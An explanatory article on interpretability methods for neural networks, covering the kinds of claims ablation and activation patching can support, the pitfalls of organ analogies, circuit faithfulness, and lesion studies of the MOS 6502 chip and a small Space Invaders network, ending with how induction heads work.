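# Functional components and organ analogies in neural networks

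## Four kinds of claim about a part of a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, are set by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs improve. No programmer decides what each part of the network will do, so researchers in the field of interpretability have to find out by experiment. Much recent work in the field concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time.

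Researchers often report that a component does something. A component is any marked-off part of a network, such as a single neuron, a set of neurons or a block of layers. Some reports name the component and the computation it performs. Others borrow a word from anatomy and call the component a brain region, a memory centre, a cortex or an organ. The same experiments can lead to either kind of report, so it matters what those experiments can establish.

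### One finding, four claims

Imagine a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. A researcher compares its internal activity on sums with its activity on ordinary prose, and 200 neurons stand out. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, and a "more active" neuron is one whose number is larger. The researcher could go on to make any of these claims:

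- A *response claim*: the 200 neurons are more active on sums than on prose.
- A *necessity claim*: without the 200 neurons the model fails at sums, and its accuracy drops from 95% to 10%.
- A *selectivity claim*: removing the neurons ruins sums but spares other tasks, such as naming capital cities.
- A *functional claim*: the neurons take the last digits of the two numbers and compute the last digit of their sum, and the network uses that digit in its answer.

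Suppose instead that the neurons only indicate that the next word should be a number, and the addition happens elsewhere. They would still be more active on sums than on prose. Without them, the model would complete "34 + 52 =" with something that isn't a number. It would still name capital cities correctly, since those answers aren't numbers. The response, necessity and selectivity claims would all be true, but the functional claim would be false.

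A better comparison task could expose this mistake. Answering "How many legs does a spider have?" requires a number but no addition, and the model would fail at that too. But other mundane explanations would still be possible (perhaps the neurons detect plus signs), and a list of tasks the model can still do, however long, doesn't describe a computation.

The weaker claims don't imply one another either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes neurons whose activity tracked the "Agent" of a sentence, the one who performs the action. Removing them lowered the score for identifying Agents by 2.9% and 1.9% in two small models, but raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. The larger models therefore did not need these neurons to identify Agents, even though the neurons' activity tracked them.

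A test of whether a part is necessary for a task can mislead, because a model that has broken down in general will fail at any task. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its main experiment. Removing a "core" from the models made them worse at predicting human brain recordings, but it also made them extremely bad at predicting text, so the worse brain predictions may partly reflect general damage. A comparison with random removals made this explanation less likely but did not rule it out.

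A test of selectivity needs a comparison task on which the model's score can fall. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which scored 99.5% on a copying task and 0.0% on the arithmetic control task. Damage couldn't lower the arithmetic score, so almost any harm to copying would look selective. When the study compared its chosen components with randomly chosen ones, the selective effect was hard to tell from chance (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a rerun).

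The results also depend on how researchers pick the neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for Chinese-specific and English-specific neurons in 17 models. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each one affects the model's errors. Removing the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the "English" neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. When they re-ranked the neurons in nine of the models by how active each was for a language, English and Chinese each came out selective in seven. The models do seem to have some language-specific structure, but which language it favours depends on the ranking.

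A functional claim can be true while the matching necessity claim is false. If a second set of neurons takes over the adding once the first set is removed, accuracy barely drops, so the ablation understates what the first set does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes such backups in real models and cites an estimate that they restore about 70% of the lost effect.

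### The organ analogy

The 200 neurons could also be described as the model's arithmetic centre. An *organ analogy* describes a component as a biological part (region, cortex, centre, organ) without stating what it computes. The evidence for one is often evidence for a response, necessity or selectivity claim. An organ analogy sounds like a functional claim because in biology, learning that something is a heart tells you that it pumps blood. "Arithmetic centre" seems just as informative, but it leaves open what goes into the 200 neurons and what comes out.

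The analogy has a precedent in the study of brain damage. Injury to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair a patient's language but leave formal reasoning intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this pattern as the template for its experiments. Neuroscientists use such cases to infer what a region is for, and researchers have also tried this kind of inference on a microprocessor, whose parts have known functions. In language models, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons by combining their activation with the sensitivity of the model's error to them, removes the top ones, and likens this to the "virtual lesioning" that neuroscientists perform with magnetic stimulation. This provides evidence about response and necessity, but the term "language core" suggests more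 than that.

Organ words are an extreme case of a common habit, which is to use wording that can suggest more than the evidence supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the strength of their verbs. They treated "activates on" as a claim of correlation, "ablating X degrades Y" as a claim about the effect of an intervention, and "computes", "encodes" or "stores" as a claim about mechanism. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted against a claim. A language model did most of the grading, with human checks. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, and that a finding can be sound even if its verb is too strong.

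### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of *layers*, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. Each layer contains two kinds of machinery:

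- *Attention heads* move information between tokens. A head takes information from the vector at one position in the text and adds it, in altered form, to the vector at another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer.
- An *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and contributes a fixed vector in proportion to its activation.

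Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of how these pieces connect. Heads and MLP blocks all take their input from one running sum of vectors, the *residual stream*, and add their output back to it. If $x$ is the stream before an attention layer with 12 heads, then the stream afterwards is

$$x + h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x),$$

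where $h_j(x)$ is the output of head $j$. The MLP block then adds its own term. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, the logit, for every token that could come next.

Because the stream is a sum, a contribution from layer 2 is still there in layer 10 unless a component in between cancels it. Any component can therefore affect any later one directly, and neighbouring layers need not interact more than distant ones. Information can also lie along a *direction*, a weighted combination of many entries of the vector, rather than in a single entry, so a direction counts as a component too.

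The number of components to study depends on what counts as a component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of two to four billion parameters. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components when counted as attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when counted as single MLP neurons.

### Ablation

*Ablation*, or lesioning, removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the network alone. The damage is the error of the altered network minus the error of the intact one. But the later layers still need some number as input, so the experimenter has to put something where the component's activation used to be. There are three usual choices:

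- *Zero ablation* puts in zero.
- *Mean ablation* puts in the component's average activation over some set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* puts in the activation that the component had on a different input.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can make the neuron look much more important than it is. For example, a neuron whose activation stays between 9 and 11 whatever the text carries almost no information, and training has fitted the later layers to a value of about 10. Replacing the activation with 10 changes almost nothing, but replacing it with 0 gives the later layers a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. The results are unpredictable, and the model gets worse.

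Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. Components affect one another through the shared residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disrupt later components that are relevant to it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point to outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity between two kinds of text will tend to pick these neurons, and zeroing them can severely impair the model. A response claim and a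 necessity claim can therefore both be true of neurons with no special role in the task.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into *deletion*, the loss of the information that the component carried, and *spoofing*, the harm done by feeding later layers a misleading replacement value. To limit spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that harms performance least. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused for the median component, so about 89% of the zero-ablation loss came from the zero itself.

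Mean and resample ablation did better in the same test, but both still caused much more loss than the best constant, which caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. A resampled activation is one that the network really produces, but it can be wrong for the current sentence, for example when it carries a name from another text.

Both methods also remove less than the word "ablation" suggests, because they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If every input is an English sentence containing a name, the replacement still contains the information that the text is in English and includes a name. This is useful for isolating a narrow task, but it also means that "the model fails without this component" is incomplete unless we know what replaced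 the component.

### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the network on a source input and saves the activations, then runs it on a second input while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value, and looks at how the output changes. The choice of source input determines what the experiment tests, because everything the two inputs share stays fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" helps to locate the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates those that deal with the language of the text.

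Patching can test the functional claim that the 200 neurons carry the last digit of the sum against the alternative that they only indicate that a number comes next. An experimenter can run the model on "34 + 52 =", whose answer is 86, but give the 200 neurons the activations they had on "37 + 52 =". The answer should change to 89 if the neurons carry the last digit, and stay at 86 if they only indicate that a number comes next, because a number comes next in both prompts.

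An answer of 89 could also mean that the neurons carry the last digit of the *first number* and later layers do the adding. Using the activations from "32 + 54 =" instead would distinguish the two possibilities. That sum also ends in 6, so the answer should stay at 86 if the neurons carry the sum's last digit, and change to 84 if they carry the first number's. Even then, the 200 neurons might only pass on a result from an earlier layer, so testing whether they compute the digit requires intervening on their inputs as well. Unlike the label "arithmetic centre", a functional claim lets us predict which output should follow from each change.

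Patching tests different claims depending on its direction. Putting activations from a spoiled prompt into a good run tests whether a component is necessary, and is the same operation as resample ablation. Putting good activations into a spoiled run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. Each number in a sum is necessary, because spoiling either one ruins the answer, but not sufficient, because repairing only one does not restore the answer when both are spoiled. If two components are redundant, either is sufficient and neither is necessary.

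### Circuits and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a small subgraph of a network (some of its components and the connections between them) that still performs a task when everything outside it is ablated. This reverses the usual ablation, since the experimenter removes the rest of the network and keeps the part of interest. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full network's performance. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

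$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

where $m$ is the intact network's score on the task, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score with everything corrupted. If the intact network scores 5, the corrupted one 1 and the circuit 4.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 85%, which is the threshold that Hanna and colleagues set for their own circuits.

Wang and colleagues also ask that a circuit be *complete*, meaning it includes every component the network uses for the task, and *minimal*, meaning it includes no irrelevant ones. A highly faithful circuit may be neither, and its faithfulness score can exceed 100%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a set of 79 heads that kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer, and an enlarged set of 189 heads that outperformed the intact model. Hanna and colleagues read a score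 above 100% as a sign that the circuit leaves out connections that work against the task.

Measuring faithfulness also has the problems of ablation, because the experimenter must choose what to put in place of everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure, and that small changes in procedure could substantially alter the same circuit's score.

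A circuit also doesn't have to be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For most of the tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

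## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Neuroscientists can seldom check a claim about what a brain region does, because nobody has a diagram of the brain that labels the purpose of each part. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran standard neuroscience experiments on an old computer chip as if it were an animal's brain, then compared the results with the chip's design, which engineers already understand. Jonas describes the circular problem the project addressed on its web page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Researchers don't know whether their methods of analysis are useful, because they lack the data to test them on, and they don't know whether the data would be useful, because they can't test the methods.

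The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and used the photographs to work out how the transistors connect. The resulting simulation of 3,510 transistors is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire without noise, and alter any part.

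*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each, or a little over 250 frames of video. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

### What it means to understand the chip

A transistor in the 6502 is a switch with three terminals. A high voltage on one terminal lets current flow between the other two. Two of these switches in series make a NAND gate. The gate outputs 1 unless both switches are on, which lets the current drain away and drops the output to 0. Inverting the output gives an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

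A few gates make a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits. Eight one-bit adders in a chain, each passing its carry to the next, can add two bytes. This chain belongs to the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the chip that adds and subtracts. Other parts fetch instructions from memory, decode them, and hold bytes in small stores called registers. When an instruction adds two registers, the decoder switches on the connections from them to the arithmetic logic unit, and the chip stores the result.

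At each level, this description specifies a part's inputs and outputs, and how smaller parts turn the inputs into the outputs. An engineer who knows this much about a part could replace it with a different circuit that does the same job. Jonas and Kording judged each experiment by how close it brought them to such a description.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, ran each game, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame.

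| Result of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped one game but left the other two running. This supports the claim that each of these transistors is necessary for one game and not for the others. Without endorsing the idea, Jonas and Kording suggest that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. Their preprint (2016) says one might conclude that such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for the game, which the published version changes to "uniquely necessary". The second wording is more careful because "necessary" describes the result of the experiment, while "responsible" suggests what the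 transistor is for.

No transistor in the 6502 is specific to Donkey Kong, since the chip went on sale in 1975 and the game came out in 1981. The game's instructions are stored outside the chip, which can run other programs just as well. Jonas and Kording call the finding that removing certain transistors stops only one game "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and a result from three games is unlikely to hold for others.

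Jonas and Kording "lesioned" a transistor by forcing its input high, not by removing it. This left the switch permanently on. If the switch is one of the two in a NAND gate, the gate still works, but it ignores one of its inputs and inverts the other. The rest of the chip then receives wrong values rather than no values, much as later layers of a neural network do after a zero ablation.

### An adder and two games

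The simplest one-bit adder is a toy example of how a part can seem specific to one game when it isn't specific to any. It adds two bits, A and B, with two gates. An AND gate produces the carry, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, produces the sum bit. The total is twice the carry plus the sum bit.

| A | B | Carry (A AND B) | Sum bit (A XOR B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
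| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a chip with this adder runs two games. *Duel* has two players, each with a start button that sends a 1 when pressed. The program adds the two signals, A and B, and starts the game when the total is exactly 2. *Solo* has one player, so B is always 0, and the game starts when the total is exactly 1. Starting Duel requires a carry, which Solo never produces.

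An experimenter who has never heard of adders now disables the carry gate, so it always outputs 0. Solo still starts. In Duel, pressing both buttons gives a carry of 0 and a sum bit of 0, so the total is 0 and the game never starts. Following the reasoning of the lesion study, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the gate is specific to Duel.

Disabling the XOR gate instead has the opposite effect. Solo fails because 1 + 0 now gives 0, but Duel still starts because the sum bit of 1 + 1 is 0 anyway. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which one lesion impairs the first behaviour but not the second, and another lesion does the reverse. They often take it as good evidence that two behaviours depend on separate mechanisms. In this chip, however, what look like separate mechanisms are the two halves of a single addition.

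The apparent role of each gate also depends on how the experimenter disables it:

| Damage | Does Solo start? | Does Duel start? | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry gate stuck at 0 | Yes | No | Duel gate |
| Carry gate stuck at 1 | No | Yes, before anyone presses a button | Solo gate |
| XOR gate stuck at 0 | No | Yes | Solo gate |
| XOR gate stuck at 1 | Yes, before anyone presses a button | No | Duel gate |

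Jonas and Kording checked only whether the game produced a first frame. An experimenter who likewise checks only whether the game starts would give the same gate opposite labels.

Every "yes" and "no" in this table is correct. With the carry gate stuck at 0, Duel cannot start and Solo can. *Forms of explanation and why they may matter* says that a researcher may conclude from such results in the brain that the damaged part is necessary for the lost function, and that the surviving function does not depend on the lost one. Both conclusions hold for the toy chip. They also hold for the 186 transistors, as long as "function" means drawing the first frame of a particular game.

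The label "Duel gate" is a mistake because it names a behaviour instead of the gate's operation, which is to output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Knowing the operation makes it possible to predict what the damage will do to programs that nobody has tested yet. For example, a scoreboard that adds one goal to one goal will show 0. Someone who knew the part only as the Duel gate would expect the scoreboard to work.

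### Recording from the chip

Most of the other experiments involved recording from the chip or analysing its wiring without damaging it.

A *tuning curve* is a graph of how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording drew tuning curves for transistors by counting each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotting the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel that the chip had most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the picture and the chip's work both change between stages of the game. The response claims about these transistors are true even though the transistors don't have the function one would guess from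 their tuning.

The wiring analysis came from an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2014), which introduced an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and positions. On a mouse retina, its types roughly matched those of anatomists. Jonas and Kording also ran it on the region of the 6502 that contains three of the registers. The algorithm separated out the transistors that hold a stored bit from one clock tick to the next, two groups that mostly serve as inverters, and a group that controls whether the registers read from or write to a shared set of wires.

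This is a success, and the 2014 abstract describes it as discovering the structure of a microprocessor. Three years later, Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive". The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the "types" are patterns of connection. Sorting the transistors into these groups does not reveal how the processor works, and Jonas and Kording needed the original schematics to find out what the groups were.

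Brain scanners and electrodes often measure the average activity of many neurons at once. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of transistors over small regions of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Different regions had different rhythms, and the power at each frequency fell off roughly as it does in what some neuroscientists take to be a sign of a brain on the border between order and disorder. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation, and their frequencies are of little use for working out how information flows.

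They then used the regional averages to look for influences between regions with *Granger causality*, a test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. The test compares two models of a signal $Y$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k Y_{t-k} + \text{error}, \qquad Y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{20} b_k X_{t-k} + \text{error}.$$

The first uses only the past of $Y$, over the 20 steps that Jonas and Kording settled on, and the second adds the past of $X$. If the second predicts $Y$ better, then $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. (They used a version that also takes account of the other regions.)

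Because the chip's design is known, the researchers could check the test's results against it. The test correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about the latest result, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, although decoding is independent, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Even if every result had been correct, the test would have shown only which regions affect which, not what operations they perform.

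The last analysis applied *dimensionality reduction*, which summarises many signals with a few, to all 3,510 transistors together. Jonas and Kording approximated the transistors' activity during Space Invaders as a combination of six underlying signals, and compared these with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. All three signals are real and important, but we can know that a chip has a clock and alternates between reading and writing without knowing what it does with the data it reads.

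The dimensionality reduction was the most successful of these analyses, but it depended heavily on prior knowledge. Jonas and Kording chose six dimensions because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they recognised three of them by comparing them with signals that engineers had already identified. A researcher without the chip's diagram would have had six unlabelled curves and might have called the fast, regular one a rhythm generator.

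### Radios and hammers

The psychologist Richard Gregory had made the argument about lesions decades earlier, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence. He retells it in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, using a radio as the example. If you take out a part and the radio starts to howl, it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor, because you now have a different machine, in which all the remaining parts work in changed surroundings. Gregory thought localisation was broadly correct, with vision in one place in the brain and memory in another, but he doubted that removing a piece could reveal what it does.

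Gregory (1961), in *The brain as an engineering problem*, also criticised explaining living things by special life forces, such as "entelechy". He argued that such words sound suitably biological but don't allow predictions and tend to discourage further enquiry.

The title of Jonas and Kording's paper echoes the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?". Lazebnik's biologists collect many identical radios, damage them in different places, and note which damage goes with which fault, whereas an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. In Brown's retelling of the essay in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), the biologists may end up with a neat chart of boxes and arrows that nobody could use to build a radio.

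Brown moved the story from molecular biology to neuroscience. In his version, a group of neuroscientists come across a computer and each applies a favourite technique. A neurophysiologist lowers an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that becomes active for certain numbers. The spot is a wire that carries one bit of a number in the maths unit, but the neurophysiologist concludes that it must be a "number representation area". Another neuroscientist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers, selects those with faulty displays, and finds that all of them have damaged video cards.

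The hammer study correctly concludes that the video card produces the display, which would help a repair shop decide which part to replace. Brown's researchers also learn to diagnose a broken disk controller from abnormal activity, without knowing how a disk controller works. So a rough map of parts and faults can be useful in practice. It worked for the video card because the card is a whole module built for one job, unlike a wire in the maths unit or a transistor in an adder. Jonas and Kording similarly allow that disabling the Atari's entire graphics chip might roughly separate its function from the rest, though they don't count this as understanding.

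### Testing the critique

Jonas and Kording acknowledge several reasons why their study was a harsh test of the lesion method. One is that a game uses many of the chip's operations at once. They write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step.

The toy adder illustrates this. Suppose the experimenter stops using Duel and Solo, and instead feeds the adder all four pairs of inputs and reads the total each time. With the carry gate stuck at 0, the answer to 1 + 1 changes from 2 to 0 and the other three answers stay right. The experimenter can infer that the gate contributes 2 to the total when both inputs are 1, and nothing otherwise. The lesion is the same as before, but it comes close to revealing the gate's operation because the new task isolates that operation.

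The measure of damage was also crude. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game and counted a game as intact if its first frame appeared. A transistor that matters only when the player scores would be counted among the 1,565 with no effect. Some of the 186 transistors that only one game needed might turn out to be necessary for dozens if more games were tested. Longer runs and more games would change these numbers, but an adder still wouldn't be a part specific to Donkey Kong.

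Medical Xpress (2017) also cautions that Jonas and Kording did not try every method neuroscientists use, and that chips differ from brains in many ways. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, argued in an interview for *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* (Live Science, 2017) that chips and brains are completely different kinds of computer, so it is unsurprising that they need different methods. Engineers can reverse-engineer a chip with a logic analyser, which records digital signals, but this would fail completely on a brain.

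Sejnowski's objection is a good reason not to dismiss a method as useless for brains just because it failed on a chip. It does less to defend a particular inference. If "this lesion stops only one behaviour, so the part is for that behaviour" leads to a false conclusion about the chip, anyone who uses the same reasoning on a brain needs to explain why it is reliable there.

Brains can often make up for damage, while disabling any one of about 44% of the 6502's transistors stopped every game. This difference doesn't explain why the methods revealed so little about the chip, because redundancy hides the effects of lesions and so makes a system harder to study. The chip was also easier to study than a brain because it is smaller, has only one kind of transistor, and gives the same result each time.

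The 6502 is a general-purpose chip, and everything that distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall comes from the program, so a search of the transistors for a Donkey Kong part was bound to fail. Brains don't have this clean split between hardware and software, and evolution and learning can both give a region a narrow job. Jonas and Kording grant that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor. A label that names a behaviour is therefore more likely to be right for a brain region than for a transistor, although it still doesn't explain how the region works.

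Tyler Benster gives a more constructive reply in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article for Stanford's neuroscience institute. He accepts that a chip-wide lesion study would reveal little about how the chip works, but says Jonas and Kording left out stimulation, in which researchers drive a part directly and observe the effects elsewhere. If they had set the voltages going into a single transistor and measured the output, he argues, they would soon have learned how transistors work. They could then have done the same with a gate and an adder, and used the wiring diagram to work out how the parts combine.

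This would probably work on the 6502. Jonas and Kording make a similar suggestion, to look for an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of a small region. But as Benster says, someone first has to know where one module ends and the next begins, and nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules the way a chip does.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the lesion study to a neural network. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical human. They then removed each neuron and connection, first one at a time and later in combinations.

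The most damaging single lesion was to a connection from one neuron back to itself. But when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed that neuron and all 11 of its connections, including that one, the network played as well as before.

This neuron is the output for "do nothing". One of the network's inputs raises its activity, and a negative connection from the neuron to itself limits it. If only the self-connection is cut, the output for "do nothing" exceeds those for the other actions and the player freezes. Removing the whole neuron does no harm, because the network can then no longer select "do nothing". Cutting the input connection alone also does no harm, and cutting both connections restores normal play.

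Neuroscientists have seen the same thing in animals, where a second lesion sometimes reverses the effect of a first. To take account of such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag ranked the parts by their *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among those who contributed. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R) \big].$$

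Here $v$ is the network's score with only a given set of parts switched on, $R$ ranges over all possible orders of switching on the $n$ parts, and $S_R$ is the set of parts switched on before part $i$. The value is the average change in score from switching on part $i$. Because 51 connections have far too many orderings to try them all, they sampled 1,000.

The brake and the input link are enough to show how this works. The network scores 1 if it plays and 0 if it freezes. It freezes only when the input link is on and the brake is off.

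- Switching on the brake changes nothing if the input link is off (1 to 1), and adds 1 if the link is on (0 to 1). Its Shapley value is the average, +½.
- Switching on the input link subtracts 1 if the brake is off (1 to 0), and changes nothing if the brake is on (1 to 1). Its Shapley value is −½.

The signs match those in the full analysis, where the brake had a large positive value and the input link a negative one. Single lesions had missed the input link and made the "do nothing" neuron seem unimportant, although it was the most influential neuron in the network by Shapley value.

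Combined lesions are therefore only a partial improvement on Jonas and Kording's method. Fakhar and Hilgetag stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes and does not reveal what the part computes. They found the brake by examining how the few highest-ranked parts were connected and how their activity changed during play. Unlike the supposed howl suppressor in Gregory's radio, the self-connection really was a suppressor, in this case of inaction, but they needed the connections and the recordings to establish this. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions less for mapping functions onto parts and more for testing a definite hypothesis about what a part does.

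### Networks without a designer's diagram

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson of the 6502 to large AI models. It compares the chip's 3,510 transistors with the about 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and argues that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. Such a theory isn't always necessary, since Fakhar and Hilgetag found the brake without one, but they had only 51 connections to search.

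A researcher who studies a language model has most of the advantages that Jonas and Kording had, and can read every activation exactly and alter any of them. Unlike Jonas and Kording, the researcher can also closely control the task. The chip study's weakest point was that each game involved many operations at once. Experiments on language models can largely avoid this problem, because the researcher can prompt the model for a single sum and repeat this with thousands of different sums.

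A trained network is harder to study than a microprocessor because it can have backup components, as a brain can, and because nobody designed its parts. So there are no schematics from which to name a group of neurons, and no list of known signals, like the microprocessor's 25, to compare with. Jonas and Kording could tell that "Donkey Kong transistor" was a mistake because they already knew how the microprocessor worked. This is one reason they recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand.

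Such a label is also harder to dismiss in a trained network than in a microprocessor. Engineers built the 6502 without any particular game in mind, but training fits a network to particular material and might well produce a component that serves only one subject. A "Donkey Kong neuron" in a network trained on Donkey Kong is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs a test that could distinguish such a neuron from a component that performs a more general operation.

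Suppose a language model can no longer add prices after an ablation but can still add ages. A researcher might conclude that the ablated neurons are for money. But if the price questions were like 27 + 38 and the age questions like 31 + 4, the neurons might handle carrying, as the AND gate does in the adder. Swapping the numbers would show which explanation is better. If the neurons handle carrying, the model will fail at 27 + 38 when the question is about ages and succeed at 31 + 4 when it is about prices.

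## Attention heads with a stated algorithm

Researchers have described a few attention heads precisely enough to predict what they will do on new text. The best-known are *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Another is a *copy suppression* head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat.

### How an induction head works

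An attention head performs two separate operations. The first sets how much the head draws on each earlier position in the text, and the second determines what it adds to the current position as a result. In a slightly simplified version of the notation used by Elhage and colleagues,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

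Here $i$ is the current position, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are weight matrices. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well position $j$ matches the current position. The second formula turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and $h_i$ is the head's output.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. If the text contains A B … A, the two heads work as follows:

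1. The earlier head, called a *previous-token head*, copies information about each token into the position after it. The stream at B now contains the information that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with the predecessor recorded at each position. B gets a high score because its predecessor was A.
3. The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which makes B more likely to come next.

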